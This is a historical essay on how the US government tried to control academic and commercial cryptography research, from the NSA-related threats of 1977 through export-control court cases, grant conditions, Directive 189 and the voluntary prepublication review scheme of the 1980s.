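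Three days before the session, Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, though students normally present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to go ahead anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman gave both talks, and nobody was prosecuted.

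The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the letter and reported in April 1978 that Meyer had written it on his own initiative. Inman, who by Corrigan-Gibbs's account took over the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter, later recalled "a huge media uproar". The agency got the blame for a threat it had apparently not authorised. One private letter, citing a vague rule that nobody had enforced against a scientist, was enough to keep two students from presenting their own work.

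### The Justice Department's opinion

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department whether the government could lawfully use the export rules in this way. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied in May 1978 that it could not, because the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to cryptographic ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed privately.

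The office accepted that cryptography could affect national security and that the government had a serious interest in controlling some of it, but it objected that the rules were too broad and lacked safeguards. The definition of technical data covered much harmless work, and licensing officials had almost no standards to guide them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court had held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to make a ban final, and prove that the ban is justified. The export rules required none of this, and an author whom the State Department refused had no right to a prompt hearing before a judge.

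The office thought that a requirement to submit cryptographic papers for review before publication might be constitutional if Congress wrote precise guidelines and included these safeguards. It did not question the government's power to license exports of cipher machines.

The opinion bound no court, and the footnote was still in the State Department's rules two years later, when the House committee held hearings on public cryptography. By then, a federal appeals court had heard the case of an aerospace company that had passed missile-related know-how to a French firm. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the court held that the rules could cover only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the munitions list. In 1980 the State Department announced that it did not require approval before publication and did not regard basic theoretical research as technical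 data. It removed the footnote in 1984.

Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, reached the same conclusion as the Justice Department. Courts often defer to the president on national security, but he argued that this did not save the rules, because Congress had never clearly authorised the State Department to censor domestic publications. Like the Justice Department, he thought a narrow statute could succeed where the regulation had failed. A contractor's report for the Commerce Department, NTIA (1981), recommended that the government reduce its export and patent restraints on private cryptography to a minimum.

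Export control of encryption continued despite the lawyers' objections. Cryptographic devices were still classed as munitions, and the government found products much easier to restrict than papers.

### Weak encryption at home through controls on sales abroad

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how export controls also limited what Americans could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products that it could export. Making a strong version for the domestic market and a weak one for export was expensive, and the two versions had to work together. Selling both also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Most companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

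Munitions licences were a serious obstacle in themselves. The State Department approved each export individually, which took weeks or months, and asked who the final customer was. A software company that sold through dealers often did not know. The law also allowed officials to block a sale even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product from a European company.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in roughly a month. Encryption this weak could not protect a business plan, but it could still interfere with the NSA's interception. The agency's equipment had a fraction of a second to identify a message as worth recording, which it could not do if too many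 messages were encrypted, even weakly.

Diffie and Landau judged in 2000 that cryptography protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications. They blamed this partly on export control, but also on the difficulty of building encryption into existing networks and the lack of demand for a feature that is useful only when nearly everyone has it. Their account therefore does not show how much the controls alone achieved.

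The rules became hard to defend once encryption was software. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules permitted, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published a book containing the program's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them. The book used a typeface that a scanner could read easily, so a foreign buyer could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not try to stop its publication.

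### Three court cases about source code

Phil Karn, an engineer, put this contradiction to the State Department in 1994. The department told him he could export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code for several ciphers, but ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition. Karn sued. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that source code was speech but upheld the decision. The judge reasoned that the government was regulating the disk because of what it could do, not the ideas it expressed, so the rule had to pass only a moderately demanding constitutional test. The judge also held that the statute barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list. In 1997, after the government had changed the rules, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional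 question.

Daniel Bernstein had more success challenging the export rules in California. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but largely left alone hash functions, which turn any input into a short, scrambled fingerprint that programmers use to detect tampering. His program, Snuffle, turned a hash function into a cipher by using its output as a stream of key bits. Only a few lines of code therefore separated a program the rules covered from one they largely left alone. In 1993 the State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code and the paper describing it. After he sued in 1995, the department withdrew its claim over the paper but not over the code.

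In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, and later that year that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority said that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It found much the same faults in the rules as the Justice Department's own lawyers had in 1978: officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer. The full court then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory is therefore not precedent.

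Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could freely export a printed chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that source code, unlike an instruction manual, does the job it describes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) an appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that the government could still regulate code for what it does if it had a strong enough reason. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under new export rules, without ruling on whether the old licence requirement was lawful.

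By the time of these cases, the government had given up its claim to license printed papers and books. It was defending only its control of code in a form that a computer could run, and it avoided a final defeat on that mainly by changing the rules. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Diffie and Landau point out that many of the officials moved with it, and industry expected little to change. The government conceded more in January 2000, when it let companies sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and let programmers post open source code if they notified the government. The courts, foreign competitors and the growth of internet commerce had all added to the pressure.

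### Export control of access to an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to require the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic shut both off for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). By the end of the month the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users who send a question and receive an answer never obtain the model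 itself, so the company has probably not "released" any technology to them. Unlike Meyer's threat, the order controlled the use of a working system on Anthropic's own computers and did not forbid anyone to publish research about the models or discoveries made with them. Anthropic could also cut off access in a day and later restore it to chosen customers, whereas Hellman could not have taken back a lecture after giving it at Cornell.

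## Conditions on research grants, and the rule that only classification may restrict

A government agency that pays for research can restrict publication even when no law forbids it, by writing the restriction into the terms of the grant. A researcher who accepts the money agrees to comply. An agency can also decline to pay for a sensitive project, or leave it to another agency with stricter terms. In principle a researcher can turn the money down, but in the late 1970s American academics working on cryptography had few other sources of funding. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994), a report for the Association for Computing Machinery, names only two agencies responsible for funding such research: the NSA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that had supported Diffie, Hellman and Davida.

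### The NSA's claim to be the only lawful funder

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme director, that only the NSA could lawfully fund research in cryptography. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's legal office knew of none. The House Committee on Government Operations traced the rest of the dispute through the two agencies' letters and memos.

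Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, made a similar claim when they visited the NSF on 20 April 1977, suggesting that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all work on cryptography. Weingarten said he had already checked, and they remarked that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, but he would not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

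The two sides came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Three weeks later Corry thanked the NSF for its willingness to cooperate in considering the "security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. In November he wrote to Corry that the NSF would send the NSA copies of proposals for information and treat any comment as an ordinary review. Applicants could have unsigned copies of every review on request, so they would be able to read and answer the NSA's criticism.

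In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, suggested that the NSA start a small programme for unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2–3 million. He added that the NSF could often cut back its work in an area that another agency supported. Inman replied that having the NSA take responsibility for "much of that work" was "most attractive". The House committee found no sign that the NSF had meant to give up the field. But Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, notes that because its funds were limited, the NSF had always left a project to a more specialised agency that wanted to pay for it. The NSA could therefore take a project away from the NSF by offering to fund it, even without the legal monopoly it had failed to establish.

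### The proposals of Adleman and Rivest

Inman tried this in July and August 1980, when he wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it proposed that the two men ask the agency for funding. Inman gave the journal *Science* a milder explanation, saying that the NSA was ready to begin funding research and these two proposals had looked like good ones to start with.

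On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". According to Landau, the NSF was willing to fund his work on chip design and on the difficulty of problems about numbers, but not his work on cryptography. Inman rang the next day and offered NSA money. Adleman told *Science* that he would not take it "in the present climate". He thought that if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he refused, he might lose his funding and have no procedure for contesting the decision.

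It was also unclear which parts of his work counted as cryptography. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can split the product back into those primes can work out the secret key. In the early 1980s a computer could check whether a fifty-digit number was prime within fifteen seconds, but factoring a random hundred-digit number was essentially infeasible. RSA depends on this difference in difficulty. Adleman studied what makes a calculation hard or easy, a central question in computer science, and any progress on factoring would also bring people closer to breaking RSA. Rivest protested that the line between cryptography and everything else was moving in a way that affected basic research. Landau asked whether the NSA proposed to suppress work on factoring whole numbers, a task teachers set for schoolchildren.

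*Science* and the *New York Times* reported the affair at the end of August. According to the National Research Council, the White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography. The NSA's programme made its first award in the 1982 financial year. In July 1981 a subcommittee of NSF advisers warned that the foundation's tight budget might soon let the NSA dominate the field, and recommended encouraging the Commerce Department to pay for research as well.

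### The 60-day clause

The NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980, with a new condition attached. The foundation could not classify anything itself, because President Carter's order of 1978 had taken that power away from it. The same order told agencies in this position to pass on information that seemed to need classifying to an agency that could decide. The award letter stated that the NSF expected its basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances". Wallerstein reproduces the terms, which worked as follows:

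1. The grantee had to notify the NSF immediately of anything developed under the grant that might require classification.
2. Before publishing or circulating "potentially classifiable" results, the grantee had to give the NSF the option of reviewing them. The NSF would refer sensitive material to the agency with the relevant expertise and the power to classify, which for cryptography meant the NSA.
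3. The grantee had to hold back publication until the reviewers had determined that the results were not classified, provided they finished within 60 days of the NSF's receiving the material.
4. If the reviewers classified the results, the grantee had to help the NSF or other agencies secure "all related notes and papers".

The time limit protected authors. If the reviewers reached no decision, an author had to wait two months at most, whereas a secrecy order on a patent application could last for decades. But the clause gave no test for what was "potentially classifiable", and NSA staff had refused to tell Hellman which topics to avoid, so a cautious researcher would have had to submit a great deal. The clause also offered no appeal or compensation to researchers whose results the reviewers classified, even though they had applied for money to do open research.

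Its legal basis was weak. The House committee pointed out that Carter's order barred officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security". The committee concluded that someone doing basic science for the NSF would almost never produce anything the foundation had to pass on. By September 1980 the office that oversaw classification had handled no cases under the provision. Carter's order also mentioned only employees and contractors. President Reagan's replacement order, signed in April 1982, added grantees by name and required them to protect information they believed needed classification. Researchers therefore had to make the first judgement, though they might know least about what the NSA considered dangerous.

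MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the clause in Adleman's award because it conflicted with the university's own policy on cryptographic research. MIT also thought the clause unnecessary, since it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for technical comment, though release did not depend on the NSA's reading them. The two sides negotiated wording acceptable to both, and the NSF made Rivest's grant on 25 September 1981, more than nine months after approving Adleman's. Wallerstein does not give the final text. Grant terms were evidently negotiable, at least for a university with MIT's standing that was willing to wait.

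### The Corson panel

By then the argument had spread well beyond cryptography. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science, and some wanted tighter controls on open publication. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study by a National Academies panel, which reported in 1982. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel.

The panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. This finding weakened the case for controls on papers, since the controls were mainly meant to slow Soviet military progress. The panel also thought, according to the National Research Council's summary, that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology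 enough to damage national security.

The National Academies panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted and that the government should classify it in rare cases. It left a narrow grey area between the two, where limited controls might be justified. To fall into it, a technology had to meet every one of the panel's criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
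- It has identifiable and direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that also have it protect it equally well.

Even then the funder could only exclude nationals of designated countries from the project and ask authors to send it certain manuscripts when they submitted them to a publisher. It would have 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. Adleman's clause had the same time limit, but it required the author to wait.

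Much academic cryptography would not have met the last criterion. Landau observed that researchers in other countries could pursue the same questions, and an American restriction could not have stopped them from publishing the answers.

### Directive 189

The White House did not accept the panel's view at once. In December 1982 National Security Study Directive 14-82 ordered officials to review the matter in light of the panel's recommendations and prepare a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. On 21 September 1985 President Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It instead rejected controls on unclassified research in most cases.

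The directive applies to fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, where people ordinarily withhold results for commercial or security reasons. The definition depends on the custom of publishing and does not mention how dangerous a subject is, so research on breaking ciphers can qualify.

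The results of such work are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government is to control it through classification. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

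To restrict research under this rule, an official with the authority to classify must make a formal decision under a published standard. An agency cannot get much of the same effect by adding a paragraph to a grant. Researchers also know before they begin whether they will be able to publish. The deferral in Adleman's award would be hard to reconcile with the rule, because it delayed unclassified work and no statute required the delay. The directive went further than the Corson panel, since it left no grey area for work that was sensitive but unclassified. The disadvantage is that nobody can predict every result. If a project that looked harmless produces something dangerous, the agency can still classify it, but only if somebody notices before the paper is published.

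Critics soon questioned the exception at the end. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the relief in universities but warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it contained a loophole. Export control was an obvious way to use the loophole, since it rested on a statute and officials had already tried to apply it to lectures.

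### The directive in 2025 and 2026

Directive 189 is still in force. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, wrote that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" when control was necessary, and told programme managers to keep fundamental research clear of export restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in guidance cleared for release in August 2025. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, reports that the guidance advises against publication reviews and presumes that the basic research the department funds is fundamental, as is applied research on a university campus. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) calls the directive "still-current", though the law firm thinks the directive's premise is under pressure.

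The exception has since grown. The 1985 directive allowed other restrictions only where a statute provided for them. Carter's memorandum added regulations and executive orders, and the 2025 guidance, in COGR's summary, refers to statutes and regulations. The executive branch can issue regulations and executive orders without a new vote in Congress, so officials now have more room to restrict unclassified research than the directive gave them.

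Universities have a practical reason to refuse clauses like Adleman's. As Mayer Brown explains, the Commerce Department's export rules exempt technology that comes from fundamental research and is meant for publication. The exemption applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for security or commercial reasons. A university that lets a funder hold back its papers on security grounds may lose the exemption, and might then need a licence before some foreign students could work on the project.

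Most of the recent restrictions concern foreign ties. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced in a press release, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, that it would no longer give fundamental research awards to firms on its list of Chinese military companies. In March 2026 the department updated the factors its staff must use to review proposals for foreign influence, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). It has also told some universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by 31 August 2026. To stay eligible for federal research money, the universities had to end what the department called "problematic partnerships".

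None of these measures stops anyone from publishing a result. But Directive 189 protects both the conduct and the reporting of unclassified research, and an order to end a collaboration comes close to a restriction on conduct. Congress may go further with a bill, introduced in September 2025, that would bar federal money for fundamental research done with Chinese universities that support their country's defence.

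### A result that nobody has authority to classify

The rule that only classification may restrict research works only if someone has the power to classify it. Suppose mathematicians at a company, using its own money and no secret material, find a fast way to factor large numbers. The result would expose every message protected by RSA, so the case for delaying publication would be strong. Directive 189 would not apply, because it covers only federally funded research. The government could not simply classify the method either, because it would have no rights in the work.

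Federal money can supply those rights, as the NSF's grant did with Davida's invention. A grant may therefore allow the government to classify the result, as well as giving the agency bargaining power. The company in this example has taken no grant. The government could offer to buy the method, or hire the company and write secrecy into the contract. It could impose a secrecy order if the company applied for a patent, and require an export licence if the company sent unpublished details abroad. None of these powers helps if the company simply posts the proof online.

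Inman told *Science* in 1978 that he wanted to find something between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom", and indicated that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were already secret from birth. Without a new statute, the NSA could only ask private cryptographers to show it their work before publication.

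## How authors came to submit papers to the NSA voluntarily

Before the NSA settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily, its director, Inman, sought legal power for the agency to restrict publications. To do so, he broke with the agency's habit of silence. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave the first public speech by one, to an association of military communications specialists.

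### Inman's public case

Inman argued that the NSA must at least occasionally break the codes that protected foreign messages, since it was still intercepting them. A broken code is useful only while its users think it is secure. Even without leaks, spies or bad intentions, gifted American academics who worked on the same problems would sometimes rediscover the NSA's methods or the principles behind American cipher machines, and foreign governments would read the results.

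Inman thought the law gave him few means of preventing publication. Export rules let the government stop shipments of cipher equipment and some transfers of technical information, but he knew of no limit on publishing private research inside the United States. The government could impose a secrecy order only if someone had applied for a patent. Another statute made it a crime to publish classified information about codes, but, as Pierce points out, private research was not classified, and prosecutors could act only after publication, when the harm was done. A trial might then expose more secrets than the publication had. Some people feared that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but Inman said in the speech that his concern was "that the government has too little" (quoted in Foley, 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*).

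Inman said that stopping private cryptography would be a disservice to everyone, and that any restriction should cover only a core of information likely to harm national security. He thought the government should carry the burden of proof, compensate anyone who lost money, and get approval from a court, perhaps a special one equipped to handle secrets. These safeguards were close to those the Justice Department had called for in 1978, although Inman rejected its opinion that the export rules were unconstitutional.

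Inman's fear had some basis, because academics had already rediscovered one secret method, public-key cryptography. He said he could not describe the danger in detail without exposing secrets, which was probably true. But this meant the public had to trust the NSA about the size of the danger, even though the NSA was the agency that would gain power.

### A draft law and a shortage of leverage

Officials inside the NSA disagreed about whether to raise the subject. In the winter of 1977–78, a board of senior staff gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek new legal powers, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. One group of codebreakers wanted him to do nothing because they feared that any public discussion would make foreign governments, especially in the Third World, think about their own codes and buy better equipment.

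Inman tried legislation first. Daniel Silver, the agency's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a board that could restrict the circulation of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, and anyone who defied the board could have gone to prison for five years. This was milder than the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no time limit on restrictions. The draft made no progress. The White House and many in Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon controls. In November 1977 President Carter had given the Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, the job of protecting communications unrelated to national security.

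In his 1981 lectures to new staff, Boak admitted that the agency had little leverage. He said it had made "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptology with nuclear weapons, but the public saw no comparable danger, and academics had approved of publications on bomb design despite the Atomic Energy Act. Grant money was another possible means of pressure, but Boak said nobody had yet used it with much force. Most of the officials who awarded the grants had come from universities and sympathised with the researchers.

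He expected the outcome to depend mainly on the good will of influential academics. He noticed that university governing bodies seemed more willing than many of their younger professors to accept some responsibility for national security.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had begun to seek that good will early in his time as director, when he visited the University of California at Berkeley. He recalled the first hour as "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if the admiral was telling the truth and national security really was in danger. They began to discuss compromises and said they wanted a broker both sides could trust. Richard Atkinson of the NSF suggested the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, and agreed that the NSF would pay.

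The council formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Wallerstein counted nine members, including university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Heyman co-chaired the group, and its members included Hellman and Davida, whose work the government had recently threatened or tried to suppress. The group had to address the NSA's concerns about publication without unduly hampering research or infringing the First Amendment. Pierce thought this might be impossible.

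The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so they never saw the evidence for the danger they were discussing. Clearances might have let them examine real examples, but they would then have had to keep those examples secret from the colleagues they hoped to persuade. They also lacked some unclassified information. Pierce records that the NSA mentioned the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules during their meetings, but in mid-September 1980, months after they had started work, they still had no copies.

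At first the members did not want national security to limit the options they considered. They eventually accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. This let them design a scheme without deciding whether Inman was right, but it also meant that nobody outside the government had checked his central claim.

### Why the group rejected compulsory review

The NSA wanted a uniform system of review and gave the group two versions of a proposed statute. One would have required authors to submit their papers before publication, while the other would have had the government prosecute them afterwards. Both covered a core of information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The agency did not define this core, and Pierce thought it would include a great deal. He noted that either version would have made it a crime to publish an article on cryptography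 without a licence from the NSA.

The group considered requiring authors to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined the field. According to Wallerstein, it rejected this partly because it could not clearly assess how much secrecy was needed. It also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary arrangement. It rejected the NSA's proposed statute and the use of the export rules as well.

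Both of the group's reasons were sound. A law that makes everyone in a field submit their papers needs strong evidence of danger, and the group had only the NSA's word. A request needs less evidence, because an unconvinced author can refuse. Cooperation also mattered in practice, because the agency depended on authors to recognise a sensitive result and send it in early, and a resentful author could avoid doing so by presenting the work as ordinary number theory. A voluntary scheme also avoided most of the constitutional difficulty, since the government would not be ordering anyone to keep quiet.

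Pierce shows that the American record of voluntary censorship was mixed. During the First World War, the government asked reporters to follow rules issued by the State, War and Navy departments, but publications that had not joined the scheme printed the information. In 1954 the Commerce Department set up an office to persuade businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, but it largely failed. The Office of Censorship, established in 1941, did much better. It issued a narrow code and identified the kinds of military information that might help the enemy, so editors knew what to leave out. NSA staff had refused to give Hellman any such guidance about cryptography.

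### How the procedure worked

In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system on a trial basis. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA decides which areas of research it wants to see, after consulting the relevant technical societies.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts.
3. An author who agrees sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
4. The NSA returns it promptly. If it wants changes, deletions or a delay, it explains why "to the extent feasible".
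5. An author who disagrees can ask a committee of five to look at the manuscript. The director of the NSA appoints two of its members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
6. The author decides what to do. Neither authors nor publishers have to take part or comply with any proposed restriction.

Authors gave up very little under this scheme. Adleman's grant had required him to hold back a sensitive paper for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it, but here the journal's referees could start reading at once. A late objection might therefore reach an author whose paper was already in print, which gave the NSA a reason to answer quickly. The NSA's appointees would also be a minority on the committee.

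The least satisfactory part for authors was the phrase "to the extent feasible", which let the NSA ask for a cut and say that its reasons were secret. An author might then have to choose between removing a good result without knowing why and ignoring a warning that might be sound. The committee of five could offer a second opinion, but the author would have to take that on trust too if the reasons stayed secret.

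Every member except Davida accepted the proposal, including the NSA's lawyer. Hellman's vote surprised people who remembered the threats of 1977. Inman had talked to him privately, and he had come to think that the agency had a legitimate interest in his and his colleagues' work. The NSA accepted the system provisionally, and in April 1982 its director wrote to the American Mathematical Society to explain how it would work. Foley notes that Inman presented the system to Congress that year as a model, although it was much weaker than the mandatory review he had wanted.

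### Davida's minority report

Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. The majority's answers to him lie mostly in how it designed the scheme.

He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. NSA officials had trouble with this too. Boak conceded that it was very difficult to tell "crypto-mathematics" from other mathematics, above all in computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, had warned the group's members in June 1980 that the NSA regarded almost everything in the field as sensitive. Because so many kinds of cipher were in use, he wrote, officials could declare nearly any concept critical to some system. He cited a paper by the American codebreaker William Friedman that the NSA had classified after it had circulated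 freely around the world for 30 years.

The majority let the NSA choose the areas, after consulting the technical societies, and relied on comments about particular manuscripts to settle the rest. This limited the harm from a badly drawn boundary, because an author on the wrong side of it could still publish. But it did not tell researchers where the boundary was, and Davida was right that they would have to guess.

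He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one. The majority had considered and rejected compulsion, and had recommended only a trial, but neither decision bound the NSA or Congress. Pierce, writing in 1984, reports that many researchers did not cooperate and that the NSA responded by threatening to enforce restrictive laws, which Pierce expected to be the export rules. But that year the State Department removed the footnote on prior approval from those rules, and Congress did not pass a law on the review of cryptographic papers. The scheme did not lead to compulsion, though officials evidently kept the possibility in mind.

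A related worry was that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. The majority was more vulnerable to this objection. It had accepted the need for restraint only as a working hypothesis, but a politician or official could easily quote the recommendation and leave out the qualification. A panel that included Hellman would also be more persuasive than the agency's own lawyers. Pierce's article shows how someone could make the argument. He presented the voluntary system as a failure and then proposed a statute for limited compulsory review. He was not writing for the NSA, and his statute would have been narrower than the agency's, but he used the voluntary system as the starting point for his argument, as Davida had predicted.

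Finally, Davida thought that restraint would harm the security of civilian computers and communications. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, reached a similar view after consulting more than 60 American and European experts for the Commerce Department. They predicted that if policy stayed the same, losses from insecure civilian systems would grow and researchers would avoid subjects close to cryptography. Foreign companies might overtake American ones as their systems became more secure. Private companies would not solve these problems, because many of the benefits, such as the privacy of personal records, were spread too widely for any one supplier to charge for them. They recommended that the government encourage open research.

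The majority could reply that its scheme forbade nothing, so an author who thought a result would help banks could publish it whatever the NSA advised. The harm to civilian security would come from papers that authors chose to cut or delay, and from students who picked another subject to avoid the trouble. No one could measure the effect of the students' choices. Walling and colleagues could not settle the question either, because their study was unclassified and left out the possible damage to intelligence. Inman knew about that damage but could not describe it in public. The Study Group had to weigh the two harms without a full account of either.

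Davida was the only dissenter on the committee, but others shared his objection. In 1982 a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors protested that the scheme and several other government measures seriously infringed academic freedom.

### The "blockbuster" that might slip through

The NSA was not fully satisfied either, even though only two of the first 46 or so papers had raised a security concern. Wallerstein reports that the agency disliked the precedent the scheme set. It feared that people would come to see voluntary review as the most the government could ask for, rather than as a step toward compulsory review, as Davida feared.

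It also thought that sending a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time was dangerous, because an editor and several referees might have copies before an NSA mathematician read it. Authors often sent drafts to colleagues even earlier, and the report on RSA had drawn thousands of requests. A review that begins when a paper is submitted to a journal may be too late to keep such a result within a small group.

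The NSA most feared that a single "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through and do serious damage. It expected the risk to grow as business interest drew more researchers into the field.

Voluntary review handles this kind of risk badly. Suppose nine in ten authors submit their papers. If the danger were spread evenly over many papers, the NSA would have a chance to deal with most of it. But if nearly all the danger lies in one paper, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the agency will not see it before publication. The real chance might be higher. A researcher with a breakthrough has the most to gain from publishing first and the most to lose from a delay. Others might not know what they had found, like McMillan and Abelson with their step towards plutonium in 1940.

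Seeing the paper would not be enough to keep it secret, since the author could still publish it. Compulsory review would have fixed this for American authors who obeyed the law, but not for a mathematician in Israel or Britain. The NSA's fear was therefore reasonable, but it only partly supported a different scheme, because no American review system could have guaranteed that a discovery of this importance would stay secret.

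### Why the NSA could not bind outsiders as it bound its own staff

Intelligence agencies do require their own employees to submit their writing for review. Employees agree in writing to show the agency what they write about its work before they publish it, and the duty continues after they leave. Frank Snepp signed such an agreement with the CIA and later published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. Snepp had to give up his profits and submit future manuscripts about the agency for review.

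Pierce explains that the NSA could not use this ruling against academic cryptographers because Snepp's duty came from his contract and his employment. Academic cryptographers were independent of the government and had made no such promise. The CIA had also given Snepp access to secrets in return for his promise, while the NSA had given Hellman nothing.

The reviewer's job is different too. An agency reviewing a former officer's memoir compares it with information that the officer learned at work and already knows is secret, whereas the NSA had to compare Hellman's paper with secrets he had never seen. If the NSA asked him to remove a paragraph, it would be telling someone without a clearance that the paragraph came close to something it wanted to hide, and he would be free to tell anyone.

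## What voluntary review achieved

Authors sent the NSA hundreds of papers under the voluntary scheme, and the agency rarely asked for changes. This shows that the scheme caused little trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that the scheme kept anything important secret.

### How many papers the NSA saw

The early counts differ, perhaps because they come from different months:

- Foley, citing a congressional hearing in March 1982, reports that authors had submitted 25 papers "without mishap".
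- Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), gives 35 papers by 1982, and says the NSA requested changes or deletions in two.
- Wallerstein counted about 46 for the National Academies' report later that year. The NSA judged that two had implications for national security, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction.

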